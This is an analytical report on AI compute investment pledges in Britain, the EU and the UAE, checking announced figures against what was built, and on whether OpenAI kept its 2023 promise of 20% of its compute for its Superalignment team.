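In January 2025 the new Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan and announced £14 billion in private investment. The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) names three companies behind the investment. Vantage, the developer of Stargate's Shackelford County site, planned to spend over £12 billion. The British cloud company Nscale pledged $2.5 billion (about £2 billion) over three years. The IT company Kyndryl promised up to 1,000 jobs but didn't say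 how much it would invest.

Two days later, ministers claimed in the UK government's *UK AI sector attracts £200 million a day in private investment* that private AI investment had averaged £200 million a day since they took office. The figure is the £14 billion, plus £25 billion from an earlier investment summit, divided by the 194 days since the change of government. It measures how fast companies were announcing investments. According to a note at the end of the release, some of Vantage's money depended on planning permission and grid connections.

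The UK government announced its largest total, £31 billion, on 16 September 2025, alongside President Trump's state visit. In the government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, ministers described the money as "injected into the UK today", although some of the spending runs to 2030.

| Company | £ billion | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 22 | 2025 to 2028 | Half capital expenditure, half running costs |
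| Google | 5 | Two years | Capital expenditure, research and engineering |
| CoreWeave | 1.5 | Not given | Data-centre capacity and operations |
| Salesforce | 1.4 | To 2030 | Its British business, including research teams |
| AI Pathfinder | over 1 | Not given | Compute, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | 0.5 | Not given | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | 0.04 | Two years | European headquarters and staff |
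| Total | about 31.4 | | |

Microsoft accounts for 70% of the total. Microsoft (2025) put its pledge at $30 billion, of which $15 billion is capital expenditure. The rest pays for its existing operations in Britain, including 6,000 employees, some of whom work on video games. The pledge covers a four-year period that began more than eight months before the announcement.

Microsoft's capital expenditure and the sums from CoreWeave, AI Pathfinder and BlackRock come to about £14 billion for AI infrastructure. Google's £5 billion covers both data centres and research, so the infrastructure total is probably between £14 billion and £19 billion, or 45–60% of the headline figure. Microsoft can easily afford its part, since its $15 billion works out at less than $4 billion a year, about 2% of its planned worldwide spending in 2026.

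### What the Guardian checked

Nscale promised a supercomputer at Loughton in Essex by the end of 2026. When the Guardian's reporter Aisha Down visited, she found a working scaffolding yard and no sign of construction, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). Nscale said it had "confirmed" its investment by buying the site, but land records still listed another company as the owner.

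The land records alone would be weak evidence, because registering a sale in England can take many months and a developer may hold only an option to buy. The scaffolders' presence is stronger evidence, because it means nobody had cleared the site nine months before the promised opening.

The Guardian also looked for the contract and found, according to The Next Web's summary, that nobody had signed the £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that the government had described. The government's January 2025 releases are slightly vaguer. They list Nscale's $2.5 billion as an investment the company had announced, and add that it had "signed a contract" to build the Loughton data centre, without naming the other party. A reader would still have taken Loughton for a commitment, when it was only a pledge.

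CoreWeave, by contrast, has installed its chips. The company said in January 2025 that its sites in Crawley and London's Docklands were both operating by the end of 2024, as promised. The Guardian found that it had put the chips into existing halls that it rented. The timing supports this finding. CoreWeave opened both sites within eight months, while a fixed data centre takes 24 to 36 months to build, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*.

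CoreWeave delivered the computing power it had promised, and did so faster than it could have by constructing a new building. Donelan's "new data centres" were new computers in existing buildings, so people who expected construction work in Crawley had more reason to feel misled than people who cared only about computing power.

The government's totals for CoreWeave are also inconsistent. In January 2025 the government put the company's British investment in 2024 at £1.75 billion. The extra £1.5 billion announced in September should have raised that to £3.25 billion, but the September release gives a total of £2.5 billion "over the past year". That equals the original £1 billion plus the new £1.5 billion, apparently leaving out the £750 million from October 2024.

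### When an imported chip counts as British investment

Ownership mainly determines whether a billion pounds' worth of chips in a rented hall counts as investment in Britain. Under the international rules for national accounts, a country's investment includes equipment that a resident business buys for long-term use, wherever the equipment comes from. A foreign company's British subsidiary counts as resident. If CoreWeave's subsidiary imports £100 million of servers, British investment rises by £100 million. Imports rise by the same amount, and statisticians subtract them when calculating gross domestic product (GDP), so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Britain gains later, from wages, rent, taxes and the computing services the subsidiary sells.

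If the American parent instead keeps the servers and rents them to its subsidiary on an ordinary operating lease, they don't count as British investment, even though they are in Britain, because their owner is abroad. Foreign direct investment is a separate measure that tracks money from the parent. If the subsidiary borrows from a British bank to buy its chips, the purchase adds to national investment, but the loan adds nothing to foreign direct investment.

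Press releases don't follow any of these rules. The roughly £11 billion that Microsoft will spend on running its British business isn't investment under any of them, but the wages it includes add more directly to British GDP than imported servers do. Nearly all the computer hardware in a British data centre is imported, and it makes up an even larger share of the cost in a rented hall than in a new building.

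The chips' location is also a poor guide to who will use them, because a cloud company can rent a server in Crawley to a customer in California.

### Loughton after the investigation

Loughton's specification has changed since January 2025. Data Center Map's *Nscale Loughton* lists 50 megawatts, expandable to 90, with up to 45,000 Nvidia chips. In September 2025 Nscale promised 23,040 chips by early 2027. At Abilene, 50,000 chips of the same family need 103 megawatts of IT power. At that ratio, 23,040 chips need about 47 megawatts and 45,000 need about 93. These figures are close to Loughton's initial and expanded capacities, so the lower chip count probably describes the first phase rather than a cut. The first phase would have been equivalent to about 58,000 H100s, slightly less than half of one building at Abilene.

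By July 2026 Nscale had planning permission, which in England doesn't require owning the land. But the 90-megawatt grid connection would not be ready for a 2027 opening, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. The company was talking to Bloom Energy, an American maker of fuel cells that run on natural gas.

By October, the grid connection, once due by the end of 2026, had slipped to the 2030s and Microsoft had ended its involvement, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026), which cited the Telegraph and the BBC. Microsoft declined to comment. It was the only customer Nscale had announced for the site, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026).

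Nscale replied that it "remain[s] committed" to Loughton and was looking at other sources of power. It blamed a "London-wide grid issue" that it said did not affect its other contracts. This is plausible, because the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, under agreements worth $44 billion until 2033. Microsoft seems to have given up on the site but kept Nscale as a supplier.

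However, contracts already in operation made up only $2.6 billion, or 2.5%, of the $103.4 billion in contract value in Nscale's September stock-market filing (EconoTimes, *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV*, 2026). The company lost $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026.

The Guardian's checks of land records, planning files, contracts and the site itself show whether a developer is serious. None of them would have caught the problem that stopped Loughton, which was the wait for electricity that can last ten years even for a serious developer.

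It is also unclear how much money the failure removes from the official totals. The £14 billion announced in January 2025 included £2 billion from Nscale. The £31 billion announced that September included Microsoft's $30 billion, part of which was for the same supercomputer. If both companies' pledges included the chips, the government counted them twice. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networks for 47 megawatts cost about $1.2 billion, so Microsoft could drop Loughton and still have 92% of its promised British capital expenditure to spend elsewhere in the country. Its quarterly results don't show whether it is spending that money there.

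### Stargate UK

OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK during the same state visit. They promised up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in north-east England by the end of March 2026, and as many as 31,000 later. The main site was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. In April, after the March deadline had passed, OpenAI paused the project. Nobody had applied for planning permission at Cobalt Park or begun to build there. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement.

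OpenAI gave two reasons. Industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and Britain had not settled its rules on AI and copyright. The company said it would "continue to explore Stargate UK" if conditions improved.

The electricity argument has some force. A site with one gigawatt of IT power draws about 1.4 gigawatts at full load, or about 12 terawatt-hours a year. Each extra ten cents per kilowatt-hour therefore adds about $1.2 billion to the yearly bill, which is 14% of Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for owning and running such a site. An extra thirty cents would add more than 40%, a strong reason to build in Norway instead.

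But British electricity was already expensive in September 2025, and the copyright dispute was well under way. Since then, the government had even introduced energy discounts for the North East's AI Growth Zone, one of five areas where it promises data centres faster planning and better access to power. It expected part of Stargate UK to be based there. OpenAI seems to have announced the project before working out whether it would be profitable.

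Stargate UK and Loughton together were to have about 54,000 chips. That is 90% of the maximum of 60,000 that Nscale was to install in Britain, and 45% of the 120,000 that Nvidia said it and its partners would deploy there. A smaller Nscale project with Nvidia and the telecoms company BT is going ahead, with up to 14 megawatts at three existing BT sites.

### Who checks the pledges

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which published the totals, told the Guardian that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". It relied on what the companies reported.

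A parliamentary committee had already asked how the department would measure private investment linked to public spending on AI. Liz Kendall (2025), replying as technology secretary that December, listed patents, publications, jobs and "private sector investment generated", but did not explain how officials would check whether a company had spent what it promised.

The department can fairly say that it isn't a party to these investments, that it can't make Vantage or Microsoft build anything, and that companies would probably announce less if every figure became a target. But ministers did more than pass the figures on when they called investments "confirmed" and "injected" and divided them by days in office. The Guardian's checks also needed no special powers, and an official could have looked up the owner of the Loughton site in an afternoon.

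In January 2026, the government credited its five AI Growth Zones with "generating £28.2 billion in investment". At London Tech Week that June, it announced further pledges, including some from AMD and Nebius.

The energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed a stronger measure, a deposit that large data centres would lose if they left the grid connection queue early. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the capacity for which large electricity users held connection offers rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts, and data centres made up at least 80 gigawatts of it. Under the proposal, published in July 2026, a large data centre would pay £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when it accepted an offer and get the money back once it was connected. For Loughton's 90 megawatts, the deposit would be between £21 million and £64 million.

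Ofgem puts the fee at 2.5–7.5% of an average project's cost. That implies a cost of about £9.5 billion ($13 billion) per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion for everything except the computers. With chips included, the fee is a smaller share of the cost, about 1–3% of Loughton's £2 billion. A developer with a customer could afford it, but one that had applied in five places would have to reconsider four of the applications. Loughton would still not have had its electricity by 2027, but the fee might shorten the wait for the next site by reducing the number of speculative projects in the queue.

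### The state's own machines

Public computing projects in Britain have a better record, though governments also make empty pledges. In 2023 the Conservatives promised £800 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Labour cancelled it in August 2024, a month after taking office, saying the Conservatives had never set the money aside. In June 2025 Labour revived the project with £750 million.

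The cuts did not affect Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, which began full service in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100 at peak. That is roughly a tenth of the computing power Loughton's first phase would have had, and about 0.03% of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Researchers can use it free of charge, which matters to university researchers who study AI safety. None of the private pledges set capacity aside for them.

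*AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a UK government progress report from January, said ministers had committed £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030. They planned to expand capacity sixfold by spring 2026 at Cambridge, home of an older machine called Dawn. They had also earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity.

The table converts the Nvidia Blackwell chips at Abilene's ratio of about 2.5 H100-equivalents each.

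| Project | Chips | H100-equivalents | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | about 5,400 | Running since July 2025 |
| CoreWeave, Crawley and Docklands | Not public | Not public | Running since the end of 2024 |
| Loughton, first phase | 23,040 | about 58,000 | None running, grid connection in the 2030s |
| Stargate UK, first phase | up to 8,000 | up to 20,000 | None running, paused in April 2026 |
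| Stargate UK, later total | up to 31,000 | up to 78,000 | None running, paused in April 2026 |

Google also opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in September 2025, as part of its £5 billion investment. The company has not published how much AI compute the data centre contains.

The size of the twentyfold target depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes Isambard-AI, Britain would need about 109,000 H100-equivalents of public compute by 2030. These would cost $1.4 billion at $13,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for Milam, so £2 billion looks like enough even if part of it goes to Edinburgh's more general-purpose machine. But the progress report presents the launch of Isambard-AI as a first step towards the target. If the baseline is the capacity that existed before Isambard-AI, the target is much smaller.

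Britain's target of twentyfold growth in public compute over five years works out to about 1.8-fold a year, while the compute sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both rates held until 2030, Britain would meet its target, but its public machines' share of the world's AI compute would fall to about a fifth of its present level.

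## State-backed sites in the European Union and the United Arab Emirates

Britain's totals were mostly private plans that the government added up. The state was more deeply involved in the European Union (EU), as a customer, and in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as an owner and negotiator. Both programmes began in the first half of 2025. By early December 2026, the UAE had two finished buildings that were not yet in operation, and the EU was still collecting bids.

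### The EU's €200 billion

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in Paris in February 2025 that the EU would "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. About €20 billion of it was for AI gigafactories, large data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In EU finance, "mobilise" usually means adding public money to the private money that officials hope it will attract. Three quarters of the €200 billion was private from the start, because a group of companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and von der Leyen added €50 billion.

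Some of the public computing plans predate the speech. EUbusiness describes a call for AI Factories, the EU's smaller public computing centres, with a first deadline in November 2024. The call offered nearly €1 billion from two existing programmes, Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, which member states were to match. Any of this money counted in the €200 billion is relabelled rather than new.

The gigafactories have the clearest accounts. Their organiser is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. When it opened the bidding in July 2026, the plan was for seven sites and €30 billion, of which €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors, as DW (2026) reported. The sums per site are in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).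 Each of four medium sites can get €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second, and each of three large sites can get twice as much. Member states match both. Added up, this gives:

| Source of money | € billion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | 1 | Secured |
| Member states, first phase | 1 | Some still completing their budgets in November 2026 |
| EU budget from 2028 | 4 | Depends on the next long-term budget |
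| Member states, second phase | 4 | Depends on the EU's share |
| Private investors | 20 | Hoped for |

The secured part is 3% of the €30 billion and 0.5% of the €200 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) also puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, and notes that member states had not yet agreed on the next budget. Even the €1 billion is probably redirected from existing programmes. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of slides for bidders, lists Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and a third programme as the sources of the organisation's budget.

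The private €20 billion seems to follow from a rule in the same slides, which limits public money to a third of a site's spending on computer hardware. If the public third is €10 billion, bidders must raise the other €20 billion. No investor has to provide it until a consortium signs a contract.

The EU and member states will buy computing time rather than pay for construction directly, and an operator can claim payment each quarter for what it has delivered. Taxpayers therefore can't end up paying for a site that hasn't been built, as they might have if Britain had subsidised Loughton in advance. But a consortium has to raise the whole cost of the first phase before it receives any payment, using the government's contract to reassure its lenders.

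### Fewer bidders, more sites

According to Mobile Europe, the Commission first asked informally who might want to build a gigafactory and planned a formal call for early 2026. EuroHPC also needed new legal powers, which it got from a Council regulation that took effect on 20 January 2026. The formal call still didn't open until 30 July.

By then the number of interested companies had fallen from 70 to about 10, and at least two consortia were reconsidering, according to The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. In April, *EU's AI ‘gigafactories’ project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* (Bertuzzi and Crofts, 2026) had described the project as short of money, late and dependent on Nvidia. In June, *EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding Issues* (Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga) reported that the problems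 were alienating potential partners. Before 2028, the EU could fund only two of the five sites then planned.

The fall from 70 to 10 probably overstates the loss. Expressing interest required little from a company, and ten serious bidders could be enough for seven sites. But if two or three more dropped out, there would be little competition.

Later that month the EU changed the design. Feedbagel's *EU reveals details for AI gigafactories*, which summarises a Euractiv report, describes a switch from five equal hubs to four smaller ones. The slides of 16 June also include three large sites. Four of the seven sites could now have as few as 75,000 chips each, below the original 100,000, but the minimum for the whole programme rose from 500,000 to 600,000. The cost per site rose slightly, from €4 billion to €4.3 billion.

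The EU split each site into two phases because it was short of money before 2028. A medium site can open with 25,000 chips and a large one with 40,000, and each grows to full size if the next budget funds the expansion.

Bidding was due to close on 12 November. The deadline moved to 3 December for the large sites and to 4 February 2027 for the medium sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The second extension was to give member states time to finish their national budgets and submit their financial commitments. Bidders who had already submitted had to resubmit.

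Earlier in November, von der Leyen put the cost of the seven planned sites at about €30 billion, and she repeated the plan at the end of the month, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *欧盟委员会主席：计划斥资300亿欧元在欧洲建设七座人工智能超级工厂* (2026). She also estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, but this is an estimate of need rather than a pledge, so it has no conversion rate.

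The schedule in the slides allows about two months from the close of bidding to a signed contract, then up to 18 months to first operations and another 12 for the expansion. If there are no more extensions, the medium sites would have contracts in April 2027, their first chips by October 2028 and their full size by October 2029. None of the investment pledged for the gigafactories has turned into computing power so far, and probably none will for well over a year.

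### How many chips the EU has, and how many it would get

The EU's most powerful AI Factory has about 25,000 advanced chips. This figure comes from the rule that a medium gigafactory must start with at least as many chips as that Factory, a minimum the slides put at 25,000. It also fits JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Three other large EuroHPC machines, Leonardo in Italy, LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, have about 30,000 AI chips between them, most of them older and slower, which brings the total for the four to roughly 54,000. Newer machines add to this, but the call documents give no total for all 19 Factories.

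McNeil (2026) wrote in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the seven sites would more than double the computing power of the existing centres. On these figures, the increase would be much larger, even in the first phase, which has a minimum of 220,000.

The slides give chip numbers in H100-equivalents, although most public descriptions use terms such as "advanced" or "state-of-the-art" processors. A site could therefore meet a target of 100,000 H100-equivalents with 40,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The seven sites' combined minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents is less than two thirds of what Epoch AI expects at Abilene alone, and about 1% of the AI compute that chip designers will have sold worldwide by the end of 2026.

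The minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents also looks low for €30 billion. It would cost around €16 billion at Epoch AI's cost for Abilene, about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, and only €7 billion at its cost for Milam, which will have newer chips. Bidders may well offer more, since the scoring rewards extra chips. Spending the full €30 billion at those prices would buy between 1.1 and 2.6 million H100-equivalents. But a winning consortium would only have to deliver the minimum, so that figure is safer to use in a forecast.

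### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Builders were breaking ground on the first gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building this first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Of that gigawatt, 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

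Money has been much less of an obstacle in the UAE than in Europe. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, so the project didn't need a tender, a new regulation or 18 national budgets. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire release, gives a figure of up to $10 billion. The lower figure is close to Epoch AI's $12 billion for a gigawatt without computers, and the higher one is nearer to its $38 billion with them, so the two may cover different things.

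### Chips by permission

Exporters need an American licence to ship Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE. The licence names a buyer and a maximum quantity, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions. A site therefore receives only as many chips as its owner can pay for, its buildings can power and the US government allows.

The American government had opposed direct exports to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf because it feared the technology would reach China through them, according to The American Bazaar. The Trump administration reversed this policy as part of a wider bargain. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, Reuters reported. Soliman (2026) calls this approach "compute diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*.

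G42 received its licence six months after the ceremony. The U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a Blackwell model. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the approvals to 19 November 2025. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes them conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it does not list, and says the department will monitor compliance. KFGO valued 35,000 of the chips at about $1 billion.

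Filling the first 200 megawatts would take far more than G42's 35,000 chips. The newswire release estimates roughly 100,000 GB300s, assuming that a 72-chip system uses 140 kilowatts. Some of the release's other arithmetic is weak, but Abilene's ratio of 50,000 chips to 103 megawatts supports this figure, since 100,000 chips would then need 206 megawatts of IT power. G42's chips would fill 486 systems and use about 68 megawatts, or a third of the first phase and 7% of the first gigawatt.

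The other two thirds of the first phase could still be filled, because American companies can obtain their own licences. Microsoft has them for its data centres in the UAE, and Oracle could own the hardware at Stargate UAE as it does at Abilene. But every chip beyond G42's 35,000 depends on another approval, either for G42 or for one of its partners. A forecaster who reads "5 gigawatts" as 2.5 million GB300s is assuming more than seventy licences for 35,000 chips each.

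### Finished buildings in a war zone

In June 2026 the first phase was still on course to operate before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On 8 December Khazna, G42's data-centre company, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Nagraj (2026) reported this in *UAE–US AI Campus* under a headline saying the buildings would "generate" 200 megawatts, but data centres consume power. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is only now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other equipment.

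Khazna has built the first 200 megawatts, which is a fifth of the first gigawatt and 4% of the campus. It has not said that any of this is running, so operational capacity appears to be zero. Three weeks is very little time for commissioning, and at Abilene two buildings that looked finished from above were still months from opening. Some chips may run by 31 December, but the full 200 megawatts probably won't be running until well into 2027.

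Nineteen months from groundbreaking to finished buildings is still quick, especially since a war in the region began during construction. The war started in February 2026, and Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

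Six anonymous sources told Reuters that officials have since been rethinking the other four gigawatts. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to continue with added protection and the rest to become a network of sites across the country, perhaps partly underground, with air defences. Reuters couldn't establish how far the new plan had got. G42 says work is "progressing as planned", but did not deny that the details were under review. Spreading out the sites would require more grid connections and construction teams, so reaching 5 gigawatts will probably take longer than it would have on one campus.

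### What holds each programme back

The EU's main constraint is capital. Public funding is small and mostly arrives after 2027, and private investors can put their money into other European projects. SoftBank has announced €75 billion for data centres in France, 2.5 times the whole gigafactory programme, although this is also a pledge. Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reported in the spring that the requirement for 65% private funding was already causing delays in some member states.

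The EU's procurement rules slow the process and limit who can bid. An EU-controlled company must lead each consortium. Bidders need average yearly turnover above €200 million and recent experience building and running an AI site of at least 5 megawatts. They must keep all data in the EU, screen their users and quote prices for computing time over the whole contract. These rules would have excluded a company with only a website and a contact button, like some of the speculative developers in America. They also mean that nobody has won a contract 22 months after the Paris speech, whereas builders in Abu Dhabi broke ground on the day of the announcement.

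Electricity limits the two programmes in different ways. The EU's minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents needs only 0.2 to 0.5 gigawatts of IT power across seven sites, depending on how new the chips are, so supply should be manageable. Price is the bigger problem, because European electricity can cost two or three times as much as American or Chinese electricity. At the upper estimate, the sites would draw about 0.7 gigawatts including cooling, and ten extra cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $600 million a year, about half of the EU money secured so far.

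The difficulty in the UAE is the amount of power the campus would need. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The newswire release's figure of 30% assumes that every chip runs at full load all year. The first 200 megawatts would add only about 1% to demand, so power supply is unlikely to delay them.

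Demand is the hardest limit to judge. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) considers two kinds of European gigafactory, one for a few large customers and one for many small ones. Europe has few AI developers that could fill a large site, so the rules let a consortium bring in an international cloud company as its main customer. This would help pay for the building but leave much of a "sovereign" site to an American company. OpenAI has been a partner in Stargate UAE from the beginning. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the full gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models, but that is not evidence of how much capacity customers there would pay for.

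Both programmes depend on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactories "seamless access" to hardware, and the draft contract terms require operators to comply with any American restrictions on their use of the hardware. The American government could therefore limit the European sites too, but American control over chips has so far mattered much less there than in the UAE because no European site is ready for chips.

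| Programme and stage | H100-equivalents | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, largest AI Factory | about 25,000 | Running |
| EU, seven gigafactories, first phase | at least 220,000 | Bidding |
| EU, seven gigafactories, full size | at least 600,000 | Depends on the next EU budget |
| UAE, G42's announced licence | about 88,000 | Approved, with conditions |
| UAE, first 200 megawatts | about 250,000 | Buildings finished, in commissioning |
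| UAE, first gigawatt | about 1.25 million | Next phase being prepared |

If the US government licenses enough chips to fill them, the two buildings in Abu Dhabi will hold more computing power than the required first phase of all seven European gigafactories combined, and will probably do so more than a year earlier.

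## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for alignment

The company that uses a data centre decides how much of the compute goes to safety, and it rarely promises a figure in advance. OpenAI promised one on 5 July 2023, when it announced a research team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to find ways, within four years, to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on "superintelligence alignment".

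### What the wording left open

"Secured to date" limits the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That amount is uncertain, because secured compute can include chips that are under contract but won't arrive for a year. Many people missed this limit. The South China Morning Post described the compute as what OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future supply. Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

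The timing was just as unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to a person familiar with the team, OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI had 50,000 chips in July 2023, 20% in each year would be 10,000 chips running for four years, or 40,000 chip-years, while 5% a year would be 2,500 chips, or 10,000 chip-years.

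The announcement also left room for disagreement about who would get the compute. It opens with a new team and compute for "this effort", which sounds like the team's budget. Further down, OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and expects "many teams to contribute". But it also describes the new team's research as an addition to separate work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

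### What the team received

Kahn's article appeared in Fortune on 21 May 2024, within days of Sutskever's and Leike's departures. Six people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. The company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. After Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

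Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five of the sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case the boardroom fight can't be the main explanation. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the team lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

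In a New Yorker investigation of Altman published in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team had "between one and two per cent of the company's compute", according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation on 6 April. A researcher on the team said most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for work that made money.

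The two articles may share sources, so the New Yorker's figure may not be independent confirmation of Fortune's account. Still, the team almost certainly got much less than it expected.

### Broken, or not yet due

In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office in the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep the promise. They asked what steps it would take to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety. OpenAI answered that it was upholding the commitment, so the request for a percentage did not apply. It also said the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company and ran over "a multi-year period". NDTV reported that Altman posted on 1 August that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

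On the narrowest reading of the promise, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver a fixed amount of compute to any team working on alignment. It could have planned to deliver most of it near the end. The 2023 announcement partly supports this possibility, because OpenAI's plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it with "vast amounts of compute". Such a project needs far more chips in its last year than in its first. Grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of the company, would not count, because the promise was for compute.

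Critics respond that OpenAI broke the spirit of the promise, even if the wording allowed what it did. It announced the compute and the team together, then refused the team's requests without saying when the compute would come. Researchers had also made career decisions based on the promise. Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

The critics have the better case. A plan to deliver the compute late would explain small budgets in the first year, but not why Murati called the promise unrealistic, if the New Yorker's account of that conversation is right. OpenAI also broadened the promise. In 2023 it had set the promised research apart from work on the safety of current models, but Altman's 2024 wording covered all safety work. This made the promise much easier to keep without more alignment research.

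### A fixed amount in a growing company

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It gives no figure for July 2023, when OpenAI made the promise. If OpenAI's compute grew at the same rate in the second half of 2023 as it did in 2024, the company had about 53,000 H100-equivalents in July 2023, and 20% of that is about 10,600.

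The table compares that amount with two larger ones, in case "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The last column assumes that OpenAI's compute triples to 5.2 million in 2026, in line with its spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

| What OpenAI had "secured" in July 2023 | 20% of it (H100-equivalents) | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
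|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips then running, about 53,000 | 10,600 | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Everything running by the end of 2023, 103,000 | 20,600 | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Everything running by the end of 2024, 386,000 | 77,200 | 20% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

The first two rows are more plausible than the third, which assumes OpenAI had arranged all of its 2024 growth by July 2023. Under either of the first two, the promise now amounts to less than half a percent of the company's compute. People who understood it as a fifth of everything OpenAI used would have expected about 350,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 33 times as many as in the first row.

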